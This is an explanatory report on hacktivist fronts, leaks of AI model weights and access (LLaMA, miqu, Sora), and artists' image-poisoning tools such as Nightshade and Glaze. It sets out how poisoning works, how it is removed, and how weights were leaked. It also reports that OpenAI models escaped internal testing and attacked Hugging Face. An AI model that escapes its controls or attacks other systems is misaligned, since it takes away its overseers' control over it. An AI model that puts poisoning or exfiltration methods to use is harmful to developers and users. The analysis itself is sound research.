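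| Check | NullBulge | Handala | Cyber Partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | AI art users, but also players of a driving game | Israel, US companies and jails, Iranian dissidents | Mainly the Belarusian state |
| Ransom demands | Ransomware and threats; no sum made public in the Disney case | None known at Stryker | Release of prisoners, no Russian troops |
| Sales | Stolen logins and OpenAI keys | None known | None known |
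| Timing | No clear pattern | Follows Iran's conflicts | Railway attack during the Russian build-up |
| Consistency | Active for a few months | Moved from the Palestinian cause to Iran's | Same opponent since 2020 |
| Court records | One Californian, no Russian group | US seizure affidavit blames Iran's ministry | No guilty plea or seized records known |

NullBulge's sales are the strongest reason to doubt its stated cause. The court case established who Kramer was and what he did, but prosecutors did not have to prove why he did it. In *Man Pleads Guilty To Disney Slack Hack Attack*, Yona reasonably calls his motives unclear. The published account of his threats mentions no sum of money, and he could have both disliked AI art and wanted an income.

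Handala does well on the two checks about money, as one would expect if a government funds it, so these checks can expose criminals but not states. Its targets and timing are more revealing, because it is hard to see what the Palestinians gain from its actions. It said the Stryker attack was revenge for Iranian civilian casualties, including at a girls' school in Minab. In June 2026 it claimed to have breached Californian water utilities in retaliation for an American strike on reservoirs in southern Iran, although no utility confirmed this, according to Kanchwala, in *Iran-Linked Hackers Claim Breach of California Water Systems*. The Justice Department says Handala also offered $250,000 for the killing of two critics of the Iranian government. *Exclusive-Iran-linked hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats to jails* (Vicens, 2026) reports that Handala more recently sent bomb threats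 to American jails through inmates' tablets, and that officials at three jails confirmed receiving them.

The Cyber Partisans fit the first five checks well. But much of what outsiders know about them comes from their own announcements, and nobody has published internal records like those that exposed Kramer.

Each check can mislead. Timing is especially weak evidence, because any group can attach itself to the news. Trend Micro's *Understanding Hacktivists* describes how several hacktivist groups joined a campaign to free Telegram's chief executive after French police arrested him in August 2024. A ransom demand can also be a disguise. JISS notes that in 2023 DarkBit, an Iranian front, presented its attack on the Technion, an Israeli university, as ransomware, though the aim was apparently to do damage rather than to earn money. State hackers may also steal for profit. Greig's (2026) *US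 sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* reports that the US Treasury accused one team at Iran's intelligence ministry of doing so.

The answer also depends on when someone applies the test, because groups change. DomainTools Investigations' *MrHex* (2026) describes hackers who first sold data and later published political leaks on Iran's behalf. One person can believe in a cause and also want money, and a ministry employee may sincerely hold the views he writes under a false name. The test is better at showing who benefits from an attack, and sometimes who directs it, than what the attackers believe.

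The evidence needed to identify a false activist usually becomes available late. Kramer, who posed as the hacktivist group NullBulge, agreed to plead guilty almost ten months after he published Disney's data. WatchGuard's catalogue lists NullBulge as a hacktivist group from Russia, which is what Kramer pretended it was. Any count of ideological attacks that relies on such entries will include his.

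## Leaks of models and access by people who want AI open

Many people believe that AI should be open to everyone, and most of them act on this lawfully, by publishing their own models or urging companies to publish theirs. Leaks are much rarer, and it is hard to show that this belief caused them. The leakers publicly gave their reasons in only one of the four best-known cases, and the company in that case cut off access within hours. In the other three, a model's weights spread online, and the leakers' motives are unknown.

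### The case for open AI

The belief is older than today's AI. The *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, dated July 2008 and signed by the American programmer and activist Aaron Swartz, concerned scientific journals. Publishers charged academics to read their colleagues' work, and people in poorer countries often could not read it at all. The manifesto called on students, librarians and scientists, who did have access, to pass on what they could read: "You have a duty to share it with the world." It defended breaking the law to do so as civil disobedience, and called for secret databases to be put online as well as published articles. The editor of Swartz's collected writings considers his authorship of the manifesto contentious, according to a 2016 repost of it on Mark Carrigan's website.

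People who apply this reasoning to AI talk mostly about power. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who examined Meta's language model LLaMA after it leaked in March 2023, said in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* that open systems prevent a monopoly in which only OpenAI and a few other companies can offer complex models. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, wrote that individuals should be able to experiment with the same tools as professionals. Supporters also argue that openness improves safety because many outside testers will find faults that a company's own staff miss.

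Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also argues for open AI on the grounds of independence. It describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Such a group can't count on any company to serve it, and a company that did could change its prices or withdraw the service. The example is fair, though Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is an advocate on this issue and has campaigned for open software for decades.

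Some artists argue from reciprocity. In *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, Elwes (2024) asked why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs is not off limits to OpenAI. Others also want ordinary people to have the tools, but don't think the companies wronged anyone in making them. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) posted a short passage on his blog, apparently quoted from someone else, arguing that a 4.2-gigabyte image model isn't a theft of every artwork on the internet and that everyone should be able to use it to learn and create.

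None of this requires breaking the law. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that supporters published an open letter on the importance of open-weight models in the summer of 2026. That October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert opened a guest lecture at Harvard, *Open Language Models* (2026), by asking who should control the technology.

### The case against leaking

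The comparison with journal articles has a serious weakness, because people can only read a leaked article, but they can have a leaked model carry out requests, including harmful ones. The developer can no longer refuse those requests or get the model back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the risks of released weights spread internationally and irreversibly, and that the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

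Once a model's weights leak, the developer cannot monitor how the copies are used or close the accounts of people who misuse them, because those controls run on its own computers. The model's training to refuse certain requests is copied with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The developer also has no way to correct faults in the leaked copies, whereas it can correct a fault in its online service for every user at once.

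In a US Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive after the LLaMA leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that a developer can update a centralised model to deal with abuse, while a released one stays available to criminals for good. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators also conceded much to supporters of open release, including that closed development could entrench the largest firms.

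That example is limited evidence about leaks. LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had not yet adapted for conversation, as The Verge explained, and the researchers Meta had approved received the same model. The leak took away Meta's control over who could use LLaMA, but the model already had few built-in refusals, and the senators blamed Meta for that too.

Presser, who helped distribute the leaked model, answered the critics by writing that people had issued the same warnings in 2019 about a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and that it had caused no widespread harm. He accepted that AI might become dangerous within the following ten years. When asked to imagine random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, he answered, "No, but we're not there yet." So he agreed with the senators that some models would be too dangerous to leak, but disagreed that LLaMA was one of them.

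The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models already pose. LLaMA became the most powerful language model that the public could download, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, so its marginal risk was above zero, but there is little sign that it was large. Around the time of the leak, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that they knew of no documented cases of the predicted wave of malicious use. Three months later, the senators cited automated conversations on Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that its makers took down partly because it gave wrong answers.

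Presser's judgement was reasonable in 2023 but would be much harder to defend today. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, OpenAI models got out of internal testing in July 2026 and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nobody leaked those models, but the attack suggests what a leaked model could now do. Someone who leaks a model believing it is harmless can't undo the leak if they turn out to be wrong.

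People who favour openness also have a reason to object to leaks. Stella Biderman, who directed EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, told The Verge that ignoring the terms of a good-faith release would make it harder for others to release anything. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research after the leak, but OpenAI became more restrictive in a later case described below.

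### How LLaMA leaked

A leak of weights has roughly four stages: someone gets access, copies the files, publishes them, and then other people adapt them.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023. The paper *LLaMA* (2023) described models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, which Meta was releasing to the research community. Meta approved applicants case by case, and they included academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. According to Presser, the leaked files included a download link that Meta had issued to one recipient. That suggests an insider, who would need few of the skills that RAND's scale of attackers measures, but it doesn't prove it, because the recipient could have lost control of the link or shared it with a colleague. Meta said only that some people had tried to get around the approval process.

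Meta's files contained four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, which are the numbers that make up a model's weights. Each parameter took two bytes, so the 118 billion parameters would take up 236 gigabytes. Presser counted 235,164,838,073 bytes, and the small difference comes from rounding the parameter counts. He downloaded the whole set at about 40 million bytes a second, which took 5,892 seconds, or 98 minutes.

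The largest of the four models is 130 gigabytes and would have taken about 54 minutes at that speed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored the same way, would be two terabytes and take about 14 hours, which wouldn't stop a patient insider.

On March 3, 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the files on the anonymous message board 4chan as a torrent. Everyone who downloads a torrent also shares pieces of it with others, so there is no central computer to switch off. Researchers who downloaded the files told The Verge that they were genuine, and Di Ferrante confirmed that they matched the official version.

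The torrent was slow at first, taking around six hours to download the full set. Presser noticed that the recipient's link still worked and was faster, and he publicised it. Meta disabled the link a couple of hours later, but Presser had already copied the files to another host. On March 20 a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), about Presser's page, which offered a program for downloading the weights. GitHub applied the complaint to a network of 403 pages offering the program. Removing them made LLaMA slightly less convenient to get but had no effect on the torrent, which had been spreading for 17 days.

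**Adaptation.** Running the largest model in its original form required expensive hardware, and Biderman expected this to be the main limit on its use. Others soon found ways around this limit. One is to compress the model by storing each parameter less precisely. *llama 65b GGUF*, a page on Hugging Face, offers the largest LLaMA in several compressed versions. The smallest takes up 27 gigabytes instead of 130, with a significant loss of quality. A user quoted by Presser ran a less compressed version on a single rented chip for $1.50 an hour. Willison's *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* describes how he ran the two smallest LLaMA models on a laptop.

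Researchers at Stanford trained a version of LLaMA called Alpaca to follow instructions, but held back its weights while they discussed it with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution similarly told CyberScoop that LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public, but that any malicious person who looked for it could get it. A leak is therefore a poor substitute for an open release, even for someone who wants openness, because it gives the most freedom to people who don't mind breaking rules.

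The leaker's motive is unknown. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. Presser explained his reasons fully, but he passed on a model that someone else had already leaked, so his beliefs are not evidence of the leaker's. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. The leak may have made that decision easier, or Meta may have intended it anyway, since its chief AI scientist, as the senators noted, considered open models key to the company's commercial success.

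### NovelAI, miqu and Sora

The other three leaks differ from LLaMA's in how the leakers got access and in what they shared.

| Case | Leaker | Access | Motive | Company's response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Unknown | Break-in | Unknown | Disclosed the breach | Weights of a paid image model spread |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Unknown | Apparently an approved recipient's link | Unknown | Copyright complaints; kept its release policy | Weights spread; others adapted them |
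| miqu, January 2024 | A customer's employee | Early access for customers | Unknown | Confirmed the leak | Weights of a strong older model spread |
| Sora, November 2024 | Artists and activists | Invitation to test | Protest against unpaid work and OpenAI's control | Ended access for all early testers | 217 videos in three hours; no weights |

NovelAI sells AI-generated stories and anime-style pictures. Its leak is the only one of the four known to have come from a break-in, which the company said affected its code repositories. Downloaders got for free what NovelAI's customers paid for, which helps explain why the files were popular but not why the intruder took them. In *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user quoted a November 2022 copyright complaint to Google that bore the name of NovelAI's owner, Anlatan. Other users dismissed the post as spam and said Anlatan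 had sent no such complaint.

Another image model, Stable Diffusion, reportedly leaked on 4chan the same year, before its official release. According to the AI Incident Database, users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The fakes harmed those people, but the developer was about to publish the model anyway, so the leak gave abusers access only slightly earlier.

The model miqu came from the French company Mistral. VentureBeat reported that users at first suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose for publicity. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and described the leaked file as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral may have traced the leak through the watermark, a hidden mark that can show which customer received a copy. Mistral had built the old model on Meta's Llama 2, whose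 weights were already public. According to The Decoder, miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest published model, in most early tests.

Mensch's word "over-enthusiastic" could describe anything from a wish to share to a wish to show off, so the leaker's motive is unclear. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion about whether Hugging Face should remove miqu, one user defended keeping the model there as "open access to knowledge" and the democratisation of AI, and added that Mistral didn't seem to care. This shows that some of the audience for leaks shares the belief expressed in Swartz's manifesto.

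The artists who leaked access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, explained their motive publicly. OpenAI had invited about 300 artists to test the tool before its release. *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reports that some of them published access to it on Hugging Face on November 26, 2024, with a letter addressed to "corporate AI overlords". The letter's writers objected that hundreds of artists were testing the product unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion, and that OpenAI had to approve every video before the artists could share it. They said they had no objection to AI as a tool for art, recommended several open video models, and hoped that OpenAI would become more open. Elwes, a signatory, credits "an anonymous hacktivist" with helping to organise the letter.

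OpenAI ended the access after three hours. It replied that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). It also apparently blocked every early tester, including those uninvolved in the protest, the sort of reaction Biderman had feared after LLaMA. The weights never left OpenAI's computers, so the public could keep only the videos.

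Swartz's manifesto told readers to stop working in secret and "come into the light". The artists came closest to doing so. Many signed their names, and they knew they would lose their place in the programme. This makes their protest resemble civil disobedience, though it may have broken only an agreement with OpenAI and no criminal law. The people behind the NovelAI and LLaMA leaks stayed anonymous, which protected them from prosecution and lawsuits but also meant that nobody could tell whether they had a message.

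### Keys, code and instructions

Only a leak of the weights gives outsiders a working model permanently. An access key stops working when the company cancels it. NullBulge sold stolen OpenAI keys, and someone who wants AI to be open could give such keys away, but the developer could still watch how people used them. Some users coax chatbots into revealing their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. Publishing a system prompt shows people what rules the company has set, but it doesn't let them run the model, and the company can change the instructions afterward.

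In March 2026 Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code revealed internal plans and can't be recalled, but it is the software around the model and did not include Claude's weights. A packaging error caused the exposure, so it was not ideologically motivated.

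The same OECD entry, an automatically generated summary, covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms used networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Such extraction usually means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. If the accusation is right, the firms gained a competitor's abilities without taking its weights, and their motive was likely commercial. Although the two events shared a headline, neither was an attempt to open AI to the public.

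### Leaking and whistleblowing

A whistleblower discloses evidence of wrongdoing, usually to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, court or journalist. The leakers described here publish the model itself. If an employee learns that a company has hidden a dangerous fault, they can give a regulator test results and internal emails that would let it step in, whereas publishing the weights would let anyone use the faulty model. An employee with a real safety concern therefore has little reason to publish weights, even if the company's channels for staff concerns work badly.

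The Sora protest had elements of both. The letter made claims about how OpenAI treated artists, and readers could weigh them against OpenAI's denial. Opening the tool to strangers added no evidence for those claims, although it probably explains why the international press noticed the letter. OpenAI required its testers to keep certain details confidential, so publishing a letter without sharing access might also have broken their agreements.

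Meta had already announced LLaMA and published a paper about it, so there was no hidden wrongdoing for a leaker to expose. When the senators later criticised Meta for giving so little thought to misuse, they relied heavily on that paper and the documentation published with the model.

A committed follower of the manifesto might reject the distinction because they believe keeping knowledge private is wrong in itself. But that belief would justify leaking any closed model, however well its developer behaved and whether or not the leak helped anyone. The distinction is hardest to defend when a company lies about its model and only tests on the model could prove it. Even then, an employee could ask for an independent examiner to have access, which would settle the question without giving the model to everyone.

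### Whether open-weight models weaken the motive

If people can freely download a model nearly as good as the best, a leak achieves less. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

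Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the gap on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The figure depends on the day as well as the method. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grew by a day for each day without a better open-weight model.

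The 2023 leak of LLaMA gave the public a better language model than any it could then download. Someone who leaked the best model on sale in December 2026 would risk their career, and possibly prison, to give the public capabilities that, by Raschka's measure, it could expect to have in about three months anyway. Someone who mainly wants everyone to have capable AI would do better to wait or to work for a company that publishes its weights.

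However, there are reasons to doubt that the motive has gone away. The miqu leak happened after Mistral had published Mixtral, and the artists who opened Sora to the public listed four open alternatives in their letter, so the availability of good open models did not prevent either leak. These are weak examples, because the miqu leaker's motive is unknown and the Sora leak was largely about how OpenAI treated its testers. But they fit the manifesto's argument, which is based on a duty to share and has no exception for knowledge that has a close substitute.

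Open-weight models also fall short of what some people who want AI open are asking for. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Someone who thinks the public should be able to inspect and rebuild a model, as well as run it, could still see a reason to leak data or code. Leaking for status or fun doesn't depend on how open the available models are.

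The supply of open models could also shrink, because it depends on a few companies, and the leading ones are Chinese. According to Mozilla, politicians in Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A ban would make leaking more attractive to people who believe AI should be open, and would give them a grievance against the government as well as the companies.

Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Someone inside a company who can compare its unreleased model with the best open one may see a gap of much more than three months. A larger gap strengthens the argument from concentrated power, but it also strengthens the argument against leaking, because the model would add more to what criminals and hostile states can already download.

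## Altering images so that AI models learn wrongly

Most artists who object to image generators want developers to ask before training on their pictures and to pay for them. Since 2023, some artists have used free software that slightly changes a picture before they post it, so that a model trained on it learns something false. The method worked well in its makers' experiments, but other researchers have since found several ways to remove the changes. Nobody has shown that the altered pictures damaged a commercial model.

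### Training without consent

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. LAION, a widely used collection taken from the web, contains about 5 billion such pairs, and its compilers did not filter out copyrighted work. Artists also face imitation by individuals, since anyone can fine-tune (train a little further) an open-weight image generator on about 20 pictures by one artist. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) found that this takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and published the resulting model.

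The same University of Chicago researchers surveyed more than 1,100 artists, 97% of whom expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. Many objected more to the lack of permission and payment than to the technology, and one wrote that if artists gave permission and were paid, "I would have no problem." The researchers recruited through artists' groups, including some campaigning against AI art, so the survey probably overstates how widely artists hold these views.

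The artists had few good options. Lawsuits take years. A website's owner can ask developers not to crawl it, but they can ignore the request, and the artist usually cannot check whether they did. More than 95% of the artists surveyed posted their work online, mostly to attract customers, and over half of those who did expected to remove some of it or post less. In September 2022 professional artists contacted the Chicago laboratory, which released the program Glaze in March 2023 and another, Nightshade, in January 2024.

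### Defence and retaliation

Glaze is meant to stop a model from imitating the style of the artist who uses it. If it works, anyone trying to copy that style gets a poor imitation, and the model's other users notice no difference. Nightshade is meant to damage the model itself, for everyone who uses it. According to VentureBeat's *Nightshade, the free tool that poisons AI models, is now available*, its makers described it as "an offensive tool" and recommended that artists use both tools.

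*New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), however, quotes the makers as saying that Nightshade's goal is "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that buying a licence becomes the better choice. The two descriptions are compatible, because a threat of damage can get someone to negotiate, but the threat has to be real. The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* calls the program "a poison attack" and advises artists not to label treated pictures, because developers would then filter them out and the poison would fail. Filtering would satisfy an artist who only wanted to keep a picture out of training. So the program does aim at damage, at least to developers who ignore artists' wishes, and some users want that. An artist quoted in Creative Bloq's *It's a watershed moment* welcomed Nightshade because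 it meant consequences for AI companies.

### How poisoned pictures teach a model

The simplest way to poison an image generator is to post pictures of cats with captions that call them dogs. A crawler collects them, the developer trains on them, and the model starts to connect the word "dog" with cats. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Nightshade* on a model they trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs. Human judges found that the model got the poisoned concept wrong 82% of the time when the training data included 500 mislabelled pictures, and 98% of the time when it included 1,000.

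Such an attack needs only enough altered pictures to outweigh the unaltered ones of a single concept. Many researchers had assumed it would need millions, because developers train on hundreds of millions. In a LAION collection of 600 million image-caption pairs, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions, and more than 92% of concepts appear in under 0.04%.

False captions are easy to catch, though. A program that checks whether captions match their pictures found 89% of them. Nightshade therefore leaves the caption true and hides the cat in the picture, by solving this problem:

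$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x^{a})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert < p$$

Here $x$ is the artist's picture, $\delta$ is the change to its pixels, and $x^{a}$ is a picture of the other concept. $F$ is the feature extractor, the part of an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and $D$ measures how far apart two such lists are. $\lVert\delta\rVert$ estimates how visible the change is to a person, and $p$ is the most the program allows. The program looks for a small change that brings the features of the artist's picture as close as possible to those of the other picture.

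Suppose an artist has painted a dog on a beach. Nightshade gets an image generator to make a typical picture of a cat, then compares the features of the two pictures. Real feature lists are long and hard to interpret, but suppose they had only two numbers, for how dog-like and how cat-like a picture is. If the painting scores (9, 1) and the cat picture scores (1, 9), the squared distance between them is 64 + 64 = 128. Nightshade then adjusts the painting's pixels in hundreds of tiny steps until its features are, say, (3, 7), which reduces the squared distance to 4 + 4 = 8. People still see a dog in the painting, which is still captioned "dog".

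When a developer trains on the painting, the model adjusts its weights to connect the word "dog" with the features it detects in the picture, which are now mostly those of a cat. One painting has almost no effect. But poisoned pictures all shift the weights towards the same typical cat, while ordinary pictures of dogs vary a great deal and shift them in many directions. With enough poisoned pictures in the training data, the model produces a cat when a user asks for a dog.

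Glaze uses nearly the same method with a different target. It makes a copy of the artist's picture in another style, such as Van Gogh's, then alters the original so that its features move towards those of the copy. Both show the same subject, so the change affects mainly the style. A model fine-tuned on the treated pictures learns the wrong style for that artist. In the makers' tests, artists rated the protection successful about 93% of the time, and 87% of the time when only a quarter of an artist's online work had been treated.

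### What the Nightshade experiments found

Shan and colleagues poisoned one model while training it from scratch and three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, while updating each with 100,000 new image-text pairs. They attacked 91 kinds of object and 30 art styles. They generated 1,000 images for each poisoned concept and used CLIP, a classifier that matches pictures with words, to count how many were of something else. They also asked 185 people to rate how well images matched their prompts. Fifty poisoned pictures gave success rates of 70 to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%.

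The damage spread to related concepts, so a user could not avoid it by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". The table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL failed on concepts at different distances from the poisoned one. A smaller distance means a closer meaning.

| Distance from poisoned concept | Concepts in group | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
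| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Unpoisoned models also failed up to 8% of the time, so the last row shows no real effect. A single attack therefore ruined about 20 concepts, weakened about 50 more and left the great majority unaffected.

Poisoning many concepts at once did much more damage. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL got worse at generating images in general. Its score for matching images to prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, compared with 0.20 for random noise. The attack took 25,000 poisoned pictures, which would be a fifth of the new training data if the number of clean pictures stayed at 100,000.

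Artists usually can't know which model will train on their work, but the attack often succeeds even when the pictures were prepared with a different model. With 200 poisoned pictures, it worked 72 to 90% of the time when the two models differed and 87 to 96% when they were the same. After researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 pictures and then trained it on another 200,000 clean ones, the success rate was still 84%. Filtering out suspicious pictures or writing new captions for all the pictures reduced the success rate by only a few percentage points.

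These results are strong, but the small number of pictures is a little misleading. A batch of 100,000 pairs would contain about 100 with "dog" in the caption, so 100 poisoned dog pictures would make up half of the dog pictures in the update. For models trained from scratch, the researchers found that poisoned pictures had to equal about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. If that ratio holds for a collection of 600 million, with some 600,000 dog captions, an attack on "dog" would need at least 12,000 poisoned pictures, all disguised as the same other thing. Nightshade's users could conceivably produce that many, but artists mostly apply it to whatever they have painted, which spreads the poison over thousands of concepts. Rare concepts, such as an unusual style or a minor fictional character, are much easier targets.

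### How many people use the tools

Shan and colleagues reported 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days. By 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade a combined 8.8 million times or more, according to LightShed, the website of a research team that later defeated both. It is hard to infer from this total how much poison is online, because one person may download several versions and never use them, or treat hundreds of pictures, and nobody has published a count of treated pictures in any training collection.

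### Removing the changes

The first serious challenge concerned Glaze. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. For each of ten artists, five historical and five living, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images from ten prompts. Five people then compared each image with one from a model fine-tuned on unprotected pictures. They would choose the image based on protected work half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

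The best method for removing protection, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then cleans it up with an ordinary image-enlarging program. It raised the median artist's rate above 40% for all three tools, fairly close to no protection at all. Even when no one tried to remove the protection, people preferred the imitation based on Glaze-protected pictures 30% of the time. The researchers had calculated a rate of at most 10% from the makers' own results. The gap probably came from a small difference in how the two teams fine-tuned their models, which an artist can't control.

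The judges were paid online workers. The researchers had wanted artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that might show the tools' weaknesses. Artists might have noticed faults that the workers missed, although most of an artist's customers are not artists either.

The Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. It replied that the method also destroys details of the original, particularly in faces and textured or high-contrast work, so an imitator who removes the protection loses some of the style too. That objection weakened when the project ran the researchers' own code, which produced better images than the project's first attempt at the method. The project then released version 2.1, which resists the method better. But an update can't protect copies that someone has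 already downloaded, and an imitator can keep those until a better removal method appears.

The two sides also disagreed about whether weak protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warned that it could persuade artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. Glaze's makers compared it to antivirus software, which is useful even though attackers sometimes get past it. The makers' argument fits artists who have to post their work to find customers, since they lose little more than a few minutes and some image quality by treating it first. But artists who were about to take their portfolios down, as many in the Glaze survey were considering, could be worse off for trusting the tool.

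Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, showed how to detect and remove Nightshade's changes. Because anyone can run programs like Nightshade, they could make many treated pictures and train a detector to recognise the pattern of the changes. They then subtracted that pattern. The detector found 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The best filters that Nightshade's makers had tested caught 47%, with many false alarms.

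Shan and colleagues had already argued that a developer who finds poisoned pictures and discards them has done what the artists asked, so Nightshade would still work as a "do not train" sign. This is a good answer to detection, but not to removal, because a developer who can clean the pictures can train on them. Nightshade's makers had never promised permanent protection, and The American Genius quotes them as saying that it was unlikely to stay future-proof. In May 2026 The Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* page still offered version 1.0, while Glaze had reached version 2.2.

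By 2026, removing these protections no longer required a specialised program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) asked general image models, including FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, to remove noise from protected pictures. On pictures protected with Mist, this worked better than LightShed. More capable models removed protection better, so protection tools will probably become less effective as image models improve. The researchers also tried to design protection that would survive removal by using their removal method in the design process, but failed.

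Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) reported a more hopeful result in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*. They studied 300 artworks and six protection methods, though not Glaze or Nightshade, and found that the same method at the same strength protects some pictures well and others hardly at all. They set a threshold at which human raters thought about half of the imitations had lost the style or were unusable. By one measure of style, treating every picture alike, as is usual, left 18% of pictures below the threshold, including 48% of the hardest quarter. Their program, which chooses a method and strength for each picture, cut the overall figure to 4% without making the changes more visible on average. But if the imitator first used a strong method of removing the protection, few pictures passed whatever the program chose, and it could at best warn the artist before they posted.

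Kang and colleagues tested imitation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, all released by 2023. Pleimling and colleagues used newer models to remove protection but did not try to poison those models. Nightshade's effect on the latest commercial image generators is therefore unknown.

### Effects on commercial models

Nightshade and Glaze are not known to have damaged any deployed commercial model. Such damage could have gone unreported, since companies rarely describe their training data or failed training runs. But if a new model drew cats when asked for dogs, the company would probably notice before release and go back to an earlier version. It would lose the money spent on the training run, but users would never see the faulty model. *Nightshade*, a commentary on the program, similarly concludes that the program won't take down a production model and depends on collective use.

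Companies seem to have noticed these tools. OpenAI said it was working to make its systems more robust against "this type of abuse", as quoted in Wikiwand's *Draft:Glaze (software)*. That statement is far from evidence that the tools changed anyone's behaviour. The tools' makers hoped to push developers towards buying licences. Some developers have bought them, but they also faced lawsuits and bad publicity, and nothing shows that poisoned images influenced their decision.

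The tools' clearest benefits are modest. Glaze can frustrate a casual imitator who doesn't bother to remove it, at least for some styles. Nightshade gives developers a reason to check pictures that they collect without permission, which takes effort even if the check works perfectly. Both also gave artists a way to act while the courts deliberated. Heather Zheng, who helped lead the project, told Scientific American that Nightshade had proved "artists don't have to be powerless". After LightShed, her claim describes artists' ability to attract attention better than their ability to damage a model.

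### Whether it is an attack

DailyAI reported that some critics compared Nightshade to a cyberattack, and Breen's *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* reported that others compared it to illegal hacking. The Week's *Nightshade* reported that Ben Zhao, who leads the Chicago project, compared using the tool to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge.

Zhao's comparison is right on the most important point, that the artist doesn't enter anyone else's system. NullBulge, which also claimed to defend artists, put malicious software on other people's computers, whereas an artist who uses Nightshade changes only their own file. The picture does nothing until a developer decides to copy it and train on it. This makes Glaze easy to defend, since it damages no one's property and artists have no duty to make their style easy to copy. Glaze also protects an artist's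 style, which the law mostly doesn't, because copyright covers particular works.

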